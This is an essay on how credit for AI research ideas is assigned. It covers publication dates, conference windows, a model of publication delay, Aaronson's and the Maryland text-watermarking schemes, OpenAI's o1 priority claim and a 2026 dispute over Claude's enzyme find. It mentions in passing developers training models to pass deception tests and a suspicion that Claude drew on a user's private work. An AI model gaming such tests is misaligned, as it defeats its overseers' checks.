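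Prompting has limits that these comparisons don't measure. Soligo and colleagues removed a direction that fine-tuning had put into a model, which prompting cannot do. Prompting also doesn't show researchers which internal change produced a behaviour. Steering may therefore be more useful for experiments than for everyday control. Golden Gate Claude, the method's most famous demonstration, used a direction from an SAE. In the benchmark, SAE directions steered the Gemma models worse than simpler directions did, though nobody outside Anthropic could run the same comparison on Claude.

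## What publication dates show and hide

The preprint on the Harvard steering method came out two months before the one on activation addition, but Turner's team had already described activation addition in a forum post. Arguments about who was first usually rest on public dates like these, because anyone can check them. A public date proves that a team had its result by that day, but it doesn't show when the team found it, which could have been a week or a year earlier.

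A publication date doesn't show what a team had read or heard. If one team publishes in September and another in October, the September team can't have copied the October paper, but it could have learned of the other project privately. The October team had several weeks to read the September paper, and may have seen the results earlier, since results often circulate before publication. For example, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) thank seven people for reviewing an early version of *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, their study of how one of Anthropic's models counts characters.

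Even the claim that a team had its result by the public date needs care, because papers can change after they are posted. arXiv dates every version, but a citation often gives only the year of the first, so a result added in a revision can look as old as the original. Some teams might do this deliberately, by posting a thin placeholder early and filling it in later. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language processing, calls this "flag planting". When it restricted preprints around its deadlines, it also restricted updates to existing preprints, so that teams couldn't use a placeholder to get around the rule.

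### Two years between website and arXiv

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes the SAE features behind Golden Gate Claude. Anthropic published the paper on its own site on 21 May 2024 but didn't post it on arXiv until late May 2026. Its arXiv identifier therefore begins with 2605, for the year and month of posting, and a search sorted by arXiv date places the paper two years too late.

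OpenAI's paper on TopK SAEs came out in June 2024. Anthropic had published its paper on the web a few weeks earlier, but the paper didn't appear on arXiv until almost two years after OpenAI's. Someone relying on arXiv alone would conclude that Anthropic had followed OpenAI. The abstract of Anthropic's paper might also puzzle them, because it presents the use of dictionary learning beyond small models as an open question, when by 2026 that question had been settled for two years.

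The paper contains clues to when the work was done. Templeton and colleagues open by saying that Anthropic's results on a one-layer model appeared "eight months ago", so they must have written that sentence in 2024. They also say that they studied the exact version of Claude 3 Sonnet then in production, which Anthropic had released on 4 March 2024. Their results on that model can't be older than the model, though Anthropic must have had it for some time before the release. For details of the training method, they refer to an informal update from April 2024, so part of the work had been public for a month when the paper appeared.

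Researchers who know the field can avoid the mistake. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026) cites the 2024 web page, although the arXiv copy had appeared five months earlier. Newcomers and automated literature searches are more likely to make the mistake.

The two-year gap looks like an exception, because other papers in the same Anthropic series reached arXiv much sooner after their web versions. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of whether models can report on their own internal states, reached arXiv in January 2026. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) dates the web original to October 2025, about three months earlier and in a different calendar year. The paper by Gurnee and colleagues also has a 2025 web version and a January 2026 arXiv version. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022),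 a study of how models pick up patterns from their prompts, appeared on the web earlier in 2022 and reached arXiv that September.

Some work never gets an arXiv date. The 2023 paper by Bricken and colleagues appears to have no arXiv version, and Sharkey and colleagues published their interim report of December 2022 on the forums. A search limited to arXiv would find the outside team's SAE paper of September 2023, but not the interim report whose method it followed or Anthropic's parallel results. Smaller findings are even easier to miss. When Anthropic published its note on dictionary learning in May 2023, it said that some other items in the same update would probably never become papers.

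Relying on arXiv dates makes Anthropic's work look later than it was and the ideas look more academic in origin. It also misses work that outside researchers publish on forums. The safest practice is to date a result by the earliest public version that contains it, and to check that version's text, since an early note may contain only the idea.

### Conference windows

Conferences also use public dates to decide which recent papers an author should have known about. Each one sets a period before its submission deadline and treats work that appears in that period as concurrent, or "contemporaneous". Conferences differ in how long the period is and in what counts as appearing.

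| Conference | Concurrent if it appeared | What counts as appearing | What authors should still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | On or after 24 July 2025, two months before the deadline | Publication at a peer-reviewed venue | Cite it if they know of it (encouraged, not required) |
| NeurIPS 2026 | After 1 March 2026 | Any appearance online | Cite and discuss it, and compare results as far as feasible |
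| ICML 2026 | Less than two months before the deadline of 28 January 2026 | Any public release | Nothing, though discussion is welcome |
| ACL conferences | Less than three months before the deadline | Any paper, refereed or not | Cite and discuss it as far as feasible |

These rules are meant to make review fair. ACL tells reviewers that it is unreasonable to expect a time-consuming experimental comparison with a paper less than three months old. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to ACL's conferences, asks any reviewer who calls a contribution "not novel" to name very similar work published at least three months before the deadline. NeurIPS (2026) limits its rule to "the purpose of the reviewing process" and promises that a submission won't be rejected for comparing badly with contemporaneous work.

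None of this establishes that two teams worked independently. NeurIPS counts any paper that influenced a submission as prior work, and it gives submissions that closely resemble contemporaneous work extra scrutiny for plagiarism and missing credit. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* says that reviewers should view recent work as independent unless the two papers share authors. That assumption may be wrong, since a team could read a rival's preprint in early January and still submit on 28 January. Like NeurIPS, ICML also requires authors to cite whatever significantly influenced them.

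Conferences also count the windows back from a deadline, whereas a priority dispute is about the time between two papers. Suppose a team posts a preprint on 1 October 2025, a rival posts a similar one on 20 November, and the first team submits its paper to ICML in January. The rival's preprint is more than two months old by the deadline, so the exemption doesn't cover it, even though the first team published before the rival. If the rival had waited until 10 December, ICML would have treated its work as concurrent, although the order of the two preprints would have been the same.

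The rules on concurrent work also change from year to year. ICLR's *Frequently Asked Questions* for the 2025 conference gave a window of four months, but the dates in the same answer, 1 July to 1 October 2024, are three months apart. A year later, ICLR allowed two months, so a paper published ten weeks before the deadline, which would have been concurrent under the 2025 rule, counted as prior work.

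ICLR's peer-review rule has a larger effect on work from labs. ICLR doesn't require authors to compare their results with a paper that exists only on arXiv, however old it is. The same reasoning should apply to a paper that exists only on a lab's website, since it hasn't been peer reviewed either. NeurIPS counts any appearance online, so the choice of date matters more there. *Scaling Monosemanticity* is prior work for a 2026 submission if the area chair, the senior reviewer who settles such questions, uses the website date, and contemporaneous if the area chair uses the arXiv date.

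SLiC-HF and DPO came out within two weeks of each other, so they would count as concurrent under most of these rules. "Concurrent" here means only that neither team had much time to respond to the other's paper.

### A model of publication delay

A simple model shows how often publication order can mislead. Suppose a lab and a group of outside researchers independently find the same result, each at a random moment in the same 12 months. The outsiders publish 2 months after finding it, and the lab publishes 5 months after.

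The outsiders then publish first unless they find the result more than 3 months after the lab does. To get the probability, draw a square with sides of 12 months, and plot the outsiders' discovery date along one side and the lab's along the other. Every point in the square is equally likely. The points where the outsiders are more than 3 months behind form a right-angled triangle with two sides of 9 months, so the lab publishes first with probability

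(9 × 9 / 2) / (12 × 12) = 40.5 / 144 = 28%.

The outsiders publish first in the other 72% of pairs. By symmetry, each side finds the result first in half of all pairs, so in 72 − 50 = 22% of pairs the lab finds the result first but the outsiders publish it first. These pairs make up 30% of those in which the outsiders publish first.

Only the difference between the delays matters. If the lab takes g months longer than the outsiders and the discoveries fall within W months, then

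P(outsiders publish first) = 1 − ½(1 − g/W)², for g between 0 and W.

| Outsiders' delay (months) | Lab's delay (months) | Outsiders publish first | The side that found it first publishes second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 3 | 58% | 8% |
| 2 | 5 | 72% | 22% |
| 2 | 8 | 88% | 38% |
| 5 | 2 | 28% | 22% |

The last row reverses the original delays. The error is just as common, but now the lab gets the earlier public date for results the outsiders found first.

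The share of misleading pairs also depends on the length of the period in which the discoveries occur. With delays of 2 and 5 months, it falls from 22% to 12% if the discoveries are spread over 24 months, and rises to 38% if they are squeezed into 6. Publication order is therefore least reliable for an idea that many people are pursuing at once, such as one that a widely read paper has just made possible.

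Close publication dates are particularly misleading in this model. If the two papers appear less than 3 months apart, the lab found the result first, even if its paper came out second, because its extra delay is longer than the gap. This applies to 37.5% of all pairs. The two SAE papers of autumn 2023 came out only weeks apart, which is too small a gap to show the order of discovery unless the teams' delays were nearly equal. Nobody outside the teams knows those delays, so the small gap doesn't show that Anthropic was first either.

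The model's assumptions are crude. Real delays vary from paper to paper. If the lab takes 2 or 8 months with equal probability, its average delay is still 5 months, but the outsiders publish first in 69% of pairs and the publication order misleads in 19%. The model also assumes that both sides always publish, so it leaves out results that a lab never releases.

The assumption that both sides search over the same 12 months matters more. If the lab's 12 months begin 3 months before the outsiders', its head start exactly cancels its longer publication delay. Each side then publishes first half the time, although the lab finds the result first in 72% of pairs. One side can therefore have a large lead even when the publication record is even, and detecting that lead requires separate evidence about the delays, however many publication dates are available.

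The model also leaves out how teams react to each other's papers. A team whose paper is nearly ready may rush it out when a rival's appears. This doesn't change who publishes first, but it shortens the gap, so some papers published days apart may report discoveries made months apart. If a team reads the rival's paper before getting its own result, its discovery is no longer independent.

### How long the delays are

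Nobody seems to have measured these delays for alignment research. The known rules at AI labs and in academia suggest that the delays vary a lot and that either side can be slower.

The best-documented academic delay was ACL's anonymity period. From 2018 until January 2024, authors could not post a preprint under their own names from one month before the submission deadline until they heard the decision. During that time they could post only anonymously, on the few platforms that allowed it. A team that finished five weeks before a deadline could therefore post under its own names immediately, but one that finished three weeks before had to wait for the decision or skip the conference.

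*Anonymity policy changes*, a notice from NAACL, ACL's North American conference, shows that two papers completed on the same day could have become public about a month apart because of the review schedule. When the restriction on posting ended, authors could post papers in the October 2023 review round from 12 January 2024, but had to wait until 15 February to post those in the December round.

The restriction applied to both lab employees and academics who submitted to these conferences. It probably affected academics more, because a lab can skip the conference and publish on its own site, while a doctoral student often needs the conference paper. It was in force throughout 2022 and 2023, when the SAE, steering and preference optimization coincidences occurred, but there is no sign that it determined who published first in any of them. ACL Rolling Review now lets authors post at any time,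 though conferences plan awards for unpublicised papers, which gives authors a small reason to wait.

The machine learning conferences let authors choose whether to post a preprint during review. NeurIPS says its rules are meant to let them have "the date-stamp of a public preprint" while reviewers don't know who they are. ICLR took papers for its 2027 conference until 16 September 2026 and planned to announce decisions 12 weeks later, on 9 December. Authors could post on arXiv in the meantime. ICLR also makes anonymous submissions public during review and reveals the names after the decisions, so without a preprint, an idea can be public for nearly three months before anyone gets credit for it.

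Deadlines can also hide differences in discovery dates. If one team finishes in June and another in August, both may wait until they submit in September to release their preprints. Their discoveries then look nearly simultaneous, although one team finished two months earlier.

For the labs, the main evidence is press reporting. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025, based on interviews with current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review and was holding "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. If the hold added six months to a delay otherwise equal to the outsiders', the outsiders would publish first in 88% of pairs in the model, and wrongly appear to be ahead in 38%. These figures can't simply be applied to DeepMind's alignment work, because it is unclear how many alignment papers count as strategic, and DeepMind's main SAE papers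 came out in 2024, before the report.

Review inside a company can also remove details without causing a long delay. Templeton and colleagues say that because Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary, for both safety and competitive reasons, they left out its size, omitted units from some plots and used a simplified tokenizer (the component that splits text into pieces). They still published about 11 weeks after the model's release.

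Anthropic also publishes informal updates, such as the one from May 2023, which can put an idea on record months before the full paper. An academic team could do the same with a forum post, but a team that waited to finish a conference paper could easily publish later than a lab.

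## Unpublished lab work as a claim to priority

The model of publication delay left out results that a lab never releases. Lab staff sometimes use such results to claim priority, saying that they already had a method when outsiders published it. In 2022, an OpenAI researcher described a watermark for AI-written text that the company never put into use, and in 2025 another said that a Chinese rival had rediscovered some of OpenAI's ideas. Outsiders can't easily check claims like these. Even a true one may not earn priority, because it isn't obvious that a discovery should count if nobody outside the lab can read about it.

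### Possession and disclosure

The argument for a lab that kept its method private has three premises:

1. Credit for a discovery belongs to whoever made it first.
2. A discovery is complete once the method works, whether or not anyone else hears about it.
3. The lab had the method working before any outsider did.

If all three hold, the lab deserves the credit, and anyone who publishes later has only rediscovered the method.

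Historians can reasonably count unpublished work as the earlier discovery. Between 1970 and 1974, James Ellis, Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson worked out the essentials of public-key cryptography at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, which kept their work secret until 1997. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976, and Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published a practical system a year later. Dated internal papers support GCHQ's account, and few people now doubt it. But the five researchers who published have kept their credit, and their work has earned two Turing Awards, the highest prize in computing.

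So a discovery can originate with one group while another deserves the credit. Origin is a fact about who had the idea first. Who deserves credit depends on what credit is for, and the first premise takes that for granted. The opposing argument starts there:

1. Researchers give credit in return for knowledge that others can use.
2. Nobody outside a lab can test, correct or build on a method that the lab keeps to itself.
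3. If private possession earned full credit, people would have less reason to publish, and they could wait for a rival's paper and then claim to have had the result all along.

On this view, credit should go to whoever discloses the method first. Merton took this position in 1942, when he wrote that recognition depends on publication. His example was the chemist Cavendish. People admired Cavendish's talent and perhaps his modesty, but Merton argued that a scientist who withholds important results fails in a duty to share them.

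Partha Dasgupta and Paul David, in a 1994 article on the economics of science, explained why tying credit to publication would suit everyone. Funders can't easily see how hard or how well a scientist works, so they reward results, and other scientists can judge a result only once it is public. Dasgupta and David contrasted this system with commercial research, where people profit from secrecy or patents. By their reasoning, a lab that keeps a method for its own products has chosen the commercial reward and has a weak claim to scientific credit.

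Later philosophers of science have defended the priority rule on other grounds. Michael Strevens argued in 2003 that a second discovery of the same thing adds little for society, so rewarding only the first encourages researchers to spread themselves sensibly across competing projects. His reasoning seems to favour the outsider who publishes, since a lab's unpublished discovery benefits society at most through the lab's products, though he wasn't writing about secret discoveries. Remco Heesen argued in 2017 that scientists who want credit have good reason to share partial results early, provided that sharing secures the credit.

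The lab can reply that secrecy is sometimes responsible. A team might keep quiet about a test for deception because other developers could train their models to pass it. If only publication earns credit, the team loses out by being cautious. That is a good reason to honour the team once its work becomes public, as happened with GCHQ, but it doesn't justify taking credit from the people who published, since they also did the work and everyone else learned of it from them.

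The disclosure argument is therefore the better guide to credit. A lab can be right that it had a method first and still be wrong to expect priority for it. But disclosure comes in degrees, and the argument doesn't settle how much is enough. The watermarking case falls between a hint in a talk, which may help nobody, and a full paper, which lets other people rebuild the method.

### Two ways to watermark text

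Aaronson's *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, given in mid-November 2022, described a way to prove that a text came from one of OpenAI's GPT models. Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher at the University of Texas, was then about five months into a year's leave at OpenAI to work on safety. His *Archive for November, 2022* (2022) dates the lecture transcript to 28 November, two days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

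A language model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, and the company's server picks one at random. Aaronson proposed replacing the random pick with one that only looks random. A function with a secret key turns each candidate token, together with the few tokens before it, into a number r between 0 and 1. If several tokens are equally likely, the server picks the one with the highest r. Anyone with the key can later recompute the numbers and check whether they are too high to be due to chance. If the model always had four equally likely options, the chosen numbers would average 0.8, against 0.5 for ordinary text. The average would stay at 0.5 if the model had only one option each time, so the test could not detect its text.

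The lecture left out the rule for tokens with unequal probabilities, which Aaronson called "a little more technical". He explained the general case in an interview that Filan (2023) published the following April. The server picks the token with the highest r^(1/p), where p is the token's probability. Suppose "coffee" has probability 0.75 and "tea" has 0.25, and the function gives them 0.5 and 0.8. Then 0.5^(1/0.75) is 0.40 and 0.8^(1/0.25) is 0.41, so the server narrowly picks "tea". With other numbers it would usually pick "coffee". The chance that r^(1/p) falls below x is x^p, so the chance that "coffee" wins is

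∫₀¹ 0.75x^(−0.25) · x^0.25 dx = 0.75,

which is the probability the model gave it in the first place. This is why Aaronson could say that the watermark doesn't reduce the quality of the text.

In January 2023, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, published a different scheme from the University of Maryland. Before each new token, their software uses the previous one to seed a random number generator, which divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It then adds a constant δ to the model's scores for green tokens, which multiplies their odds against red tokens by e^δ. The detector counts the green tokens, G, in a text of T tokens and computes

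z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)),

where γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. In one sample, 28 of 36 tokens were green when chance predicted 9, and the probability of that happening by luck is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴. With a threshold of z = 4, the test wrongly flags about 3 human texts in 100,000. At that threshold, it caught 98.4% of the watermarked passages in a trial with 200 tokens each.

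Unlike Aaronson's scheme, this one changes the model's probabilities. If δ is 2 and only "tea" is green, its probability rises from 0.25 to 0.71. If only "coffee" is green, its probability rises from 0.75 to 0.96. These changes don't cancel out when averaged over random lists that each cover half the vocabulary, and the probability of "coffee" falls from 0.75 to 0.69.

| | Aaronson, November 2022 | Kirchenbauer and colleagues, January 2023 |
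|---|---|---|
| Where it appeared | Student lecture, then a blog post | Preprint |
| Method | Outline, with the rule for equally likely tokens | Complete algorithms |
| Effect on the model's probabilities | None on average | Favours green tokens |
| Evidence | A few sentences about a prototype | Statistical analysis and experiments |
| Code | Private | Public |

Both schemes use earlier tokens to generate random-looking numbers, use those numbers to influence the choice of the next token, and later test the text for traces of that influence. They are related answers to the same problem, which satisfies Elkana's test for a simultaneous discovery, but the algorithms are clearly different. Aaronson was first to describe the general approach publicly, while the Maryland group was first to provide a complete method that others could run and test.

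The Maryland group had read Aaronson's outline before releasing its preprint, since the paper cites his announcement and notes that the details were not yet available. The preprint appeared two months after the lecture, so the lecture may have prompted the project or the project may already have been under way, and no public evidence settles which.

Aaronson doesn't seem to have published a paper of his own. In November 2022 he hoped to share details "soon", and said that the OpenAI engineer Hendrik Kirchner had built a working prototype that needed a few hundred tokens to give a reasonable signal. *Reform AI Alignment* (Aaronson, 2023), a set of slides from 7 May 2023, still listed a "non-deployed prototype" and a "paper in preparation". In *Theory and AI Alignment*, from late 2025, Aaronson said that OpenAI had never deployed the method, partly for fear that customers would dislike watermarks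 and leave. He added that Google DeepMind had deployed something he considered "extremely similar" in its Gemini models.

Other researchers have had to cite the talks. *Ensemble Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2024), published two years after the lecture, lists the Maryland scheme among "successful watermark implementations" and then mentions "ongoing research" by Aaronson, with the dates 2022 and 2023. The Maryland scheme, meanwhile, became known as KGW, after its paper's first three authors. *Optimizing watermarks for large language models* (2023) uses that name, and *Beyond Heuristic Tuning* (2026) still analyses the scheme under it.

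Aaronson has still received credit, though. The organisers of a watermarking workshop at ICLR invited him to speak, and he thinks the scheme is probably his best-known work in AI safety (Aaronson, 2025). A public lecture and blog post were enough to earn him this recognition, which supports the disclosure argument. His private work with Kirchner between the summer and November 2022 has added almost nothing to that recognition.

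### Evidence for what a lab had

Claims about private work vary a great deal in how well anyone can check them.

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recollection | Roughly when people believe they had the idea | Memory shifts, and the person remembering often has a stake in the answer |
| Dated notes | What the writer was thinking on a given day | The owner chooses which notes to release and can alter dates |
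| Partial disclosure | That the team had at least the public part by then | The missing part may have come later |
| Code history | The order in which the method took shape | Programmers can set the dates on their own saved changes |
| A product that uses the method | That the method worked well enough to use | Outsiders often can't tell which method a product uses |
| Cryptographic timestamp | That an exact file existed by a given date | It doesn't show who devised the method or whether it worked |

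These kinds of evidence are most useful together. Aaronson recalled in 2025 that he had devised his scheme before ChatGPT came out, and the lecture confirms this. It doesn't confirm that he already had the general rule, although his remark about the technical details makes that likely. The evidence for Turner's forecast about steering vectors likewise comes partly from the public record and partly from his own notes.

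Code history is stronger evidence when somebody else keeps a copy. A programmer can give a saved change any date in Git, the standard tool for tracking code, but can't easily alter a hosting company's record of when the change arrived. A lab that keeps its code only on its own servers has no such outside record.

A product can prove that a lab had a method only if outsiders can recognise the method in it. Aaronson designed his watermark to be unnoticeable to users without the key, so even widespread use would have proved little until OpenAI released the key or a detector. Training methods are even harder to detect from outside. For example, Anthropic has said it uses inoculation prompting on its own models, but users can't tell this from the models' answers.

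A cryptographic timestamp avoids most of these problems. The lab puts the method, code and results in a file, adds a random string so that nobody can guess the contents, and runs the file through a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint. It then posts the fingerprint publicly. If a dispute arises later, the lab releases the file and anyone can recompute the fingerprint. Changing a single character would change the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same one.

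Scientists used a cruder version of timestamped fingerprints in the seventeenth century. Robert Hooke published his law of springs as an anagram in 1676 and revealed the solution two years later. The anagram let him prove that he had the law in 1676, but it didn't tell anyone how springs behave. Modern timestamps have the same limitation. They also allow a new kind of cheating, because a lab could post fingerprints of fifty different guesses and reveal only the one that turned out to be right.

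Posting a fingerprint takes minutes and gives away no secrets, so a lab that withheld a method for safety or commercial reasons could still have proof of the date. No lab appears to have produced a fingerprint to support a claim over SAEs, preference optimization, steering or watermarking.

### OpenAI's claim about o1

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. The company said it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, and that performance improved with more training and more time spent on each answer. It didn't publish the algorithm, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users.

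In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model with abilities similar to those of OpenAI's o1, together with a preprint that explained how it worked. On 28 January Mark Chen, who led research at OpenAI, congratulated DeepSeek on social media and said its paper showed that it had independently found some of the core ideas OpenAI had found on the way to o1.

The claim is probably true in some form. OpenAI had o1 working as a product four months before DeepSeek's paper, so the methods behind it must be at least that old. But Chen didn't name the ideas or release any records, and o1 itself doesn't show which ideas OpenAI used, because many training recipes could produce a model that reasons at length. The claim is also too vague to refute. If an OpenAI document from 2023 described only one of DeepSeek's techniques, it would still be true that OpenAI had found "some" of the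 core ideas.

DeepSeek's contribution is much easier to identify. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explained in September 2025 that the company rewarded its model for correct answers instead of teaching it to follow reasoning examples that people had selected. DeepSeek also saved computation by having the model score its own attempts with estimates instead of using a separate algorithm, as other systems do. Huan Sun of Ohio State University told the magazine that almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models might have drawn on R1 in some way. By the disclosure argument, DeepSeek earned credit for this work even if OpenAI had all the ideas first.

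Chen used the word "independently" in the same month that the press reported that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training on OpenAI models' outputs. The suspicion could be correct without contradicting Chen, since a company might work out a training method alone and still use a rival's text as data. DeepSeek told the referees of its paper in *Nature* that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the underlying model had learned from web pages, some of which would contain AI-generated text. Lewis Tunstall, one of the referees, couldn't be completely sure, but judging from other labs' attempts at replication, he thought copying wasn't needed to explain R1.

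### A claim against a lab

Unpublished ideas can also belong to outsiders. The best-documented case is a 2026 dispute in biology, not alignment, but it raises the same questions with the roles reversed.

On 23 September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a new enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. About 950 copies of Claude, working as agents for 21 hours, had searched a DNA database "with only high-level direction from our scientists". They picked out a known enzyme that sits next to a partner gene and a long series of evenly spaced repeats. This layout resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. Nobody yet knows what the new system does.

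Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team already knew about the discovery. Carl Zimmer reported his objection that week in The New York Times, in a story that The Irish Times reprinted as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), which summarises the Times story, Mestre had come across the enzymes in 2022 and the team had known of the repeats for more than a year. The team hadn't published anything on them, but it had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished findings with it. Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this material.

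Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. In October, Hunt reported for CNN in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) that Mestre considered the two results "essentially the same finding". Mestre didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), Mestre kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems in a private Claude account, but says he can't prove that anyone took his work.

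Mestre and Anthropic could both be telling the truth. If his team noticed the repeats in 2025 and Claude found them in a public database in 2026 without any help from his chats, this is an ordinary case of multiple discovery. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told the Times that many people in the field already knew about these systems. That makes an independent discovery more plausible, but it also weakens any claim to novelty.

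Anthropic has better records than most discoverers. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, a technical report by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, uses transcripts of the agents' sessions to show that Claude spotted the repeats while looking directly at the DNA. The team also traced the behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. If those signals respond to repeats in general, this is evidence that Claude noticed the pattern rather than recalling it. But Anthropic holds the transcripts and did the analysis, and a transcript of a search doesn't show what the model learned in training.

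Bot Mutiny notes that, according to the technical report, the search ran without human intervention, but that in the second phase the human authors directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. The transcripts are therefore better evidence of who noticed the repeats than of who worked out why they might matter.

Mestre's evidence is weaker for now, because outsiders have only his recollection. His drafts could strengthen it if he wrote them with Claude, because Anthropic's servers should then hold dated copies that he couldn't have altered. With his permission, a third party could compare those copies with the technical report. The comparison could show that he had the finding first, but not that Anthropic's model learned it from him.

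Anthropic's reply about published work relies on the disclosure argument, which would give the company priority for the system it described, while Mestre relies on possession. Anyone who thinks OpenAI deserves credit for unpublished ideas behind o1 should take Mestre's claim just as seriously, and should ask him and OpenAI for the same evidence. Mestre has stopped using Claude, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026). Alignment researchers who draft papers with a lab's model while working on the same problems as that lab's staff could end up in a similar position.

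### How withheld work biases the count

One could try to find out whether alignment ideas come mainly from labs or from outside by counting who first published each known method. Unpublished lab work distorts that count, and the direction of the distortion depends on what the labs withhold.

Suppose a lab and some outside researchers both find the same 100 ideas, and each side finds 50 of them first. The outsiders publish everything. To set aside the problem of delays, suppose also that when both sides publish an idea, whoever found it first publishes it first. One natural way to count who was first is to look only at the ideas both sides have published. The other is to credit each of the 100 ideas to whoever published it first.

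| What the lab withholds | Coincidences on record | Lab first among these | Ideas credited to the lab, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| 40% of all its results | 60 | 50% | 30 |
| 40% of the results it found first | 80 | 38% | 30 |
| 40% of the results it found second | 80 | 63% | 50 |

A lab that keeps its best discoveries for its products will look less original than it is by either count. Neither count includes ideas that only the lab found, unless the lab publishes them. If people study only the cases where a lab and outsiders reached the same idea, a lab will look more original than it is if it drops projects whenever outsiders publish first, because those cases leave no record. The same company could plausibly do both.

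Labs probably withhold some kinds of work more than others. Aaronson told his audience in 2022 that OpenAI didn't allow him to discuss the capabilities of its latest systems but was "very happy" for him to talk about safety. If that is typical, the published record should be fairly complete for methods useful only for safety, and less so for those that also improve products. Preference optimization is the obvious candidate for the second group, because companies use it to make models more helpful as well as safer. An apparent academic lead in preference optimization is weaker evidence that academics were first than a lead in a method with little commercial use.

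Adding labs' own claims to the count would introduce the opposite bias. Staff who remember having an idea before a rival's paper have a reason to say so, as Chen did, but staff who never thought of it have no reason to mention that. Outsiders' unpublished work is missing too, and nobody knows how much there is. Mestre's team had spent four years on its enzymes before Anthropic's announcement, without which few people outside the field would have heard of them.

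## How citation moves credit

Aaronson seems never to have published a paper on his watermark, but he is known for it because later papers cited his talks. Other researchers have published more and received less credit. Being first earns credit only if other researchers recognize it, which they mostly do by citing, so the credit can go to someone who came second.

Authors may fail to credit earlier work because they don't know about it, because they know about it and leave it out, or because they cite only the most famous version of the idea. Readers can't tell the first two apart from a reference list, since the earlier work is missing either way. The third is easier to detect, because readers can compare the cited paper with older ones.

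Activation patching is an example. Researchers run a model on two inputs, copy some of the activations from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that Neel Nanda's popular 2022 guide to the field credited this technique to ROME, a paper from the same year. Teams led by Jesse Vig and Atticus Geiger had already used it on neural networks in 2020. University researchers also wrote ROME, so no company gained from the mistake.

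*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), a report from the start-up Guide Labs, cites Turner and colleagues for steering vectors in its review of steering methods. The review doesn't mention Subramani and colleagues, who had published steering vectors under that name a year before Turner's group.

One such citation does little harm, and authors may have good reason to send readers to the clearest version of an idea. But newcomers find older work by following references. Once authors stop citing a precursor, fewer people come across it, and later authors leave it out because they have never heard of it.

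### Two communities with separate venues

Saphra and Wiegreffe trace many of the missing citations in interpretability to a split between two communities. By 2016, language researchers were publishing studies of what neural networks learn about grammar. They held their first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and ACL added a conference track for this kind of research in 2020.

The other community grew out of research on image recognition. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish his group's work from methods that highlight the pixels a classifier relies on. Some of that group moved to Anthropic and turned to language models in 2021. By then, the older community had been studying similar questions for years.

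Until mid-2023, the mechanistic researchers mostly shared their results on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops, and rarely published on arXiv or at conferences. Some people in the alignment community argued against publishing because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI capabilities. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that ACL's old restrictions on preprints also discouraged mechanistic researchers from submitting there. Popular introductions to the field often began their reading lists in 2021 or 2022, so people who learned from them could easily miss the earlier work.

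On this account, many citations are missing because researchers in each community didn't know about the other's work, and many language researchers didn't know that the other community existed. Saphra and Wiegreffe have a stake in the dispute because their earlier papers belong to the older community. Much of their evidence of friction comes from social media, including Belinkov's complaint about *Representation Engineering* and a joke by Jacob Andreas about the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". The posts are evidence that people felt overlooked, but not of how often they were.

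This split doesn't separate labs from outside researchers, because the mechanistic community included both Anthropic staff and independent forum writers. A mechanistic paper that fails to cite work from BlackboxNLP takes credit from the older community, but a lab benefits only if its staff wrote the paper.

### Old fields under new names

In 2023 Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, argued more broadly that safety researchers working on interpretability had reinvented, reframed or renamed several existing fields. One of his main examples was superposition, the idea that led to sparse autoencoders. Machine learning researchers had written about the "entanglement" of concepts across neurons since at least 2012. In 2016 Arora and colleagues described words with several meanings as "polysemous" and their vectors as being in "superposition". In 2020 Olah's group used "polysemantic"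 and "superposition" for neurons and features.

Casper said the group's 2020 article mentioned research on entanglement but didn't cite any of it. He thought the group knew this research when it wrote the article. He also said one of the group's 2022 papers discussed related work much more thoroughly.

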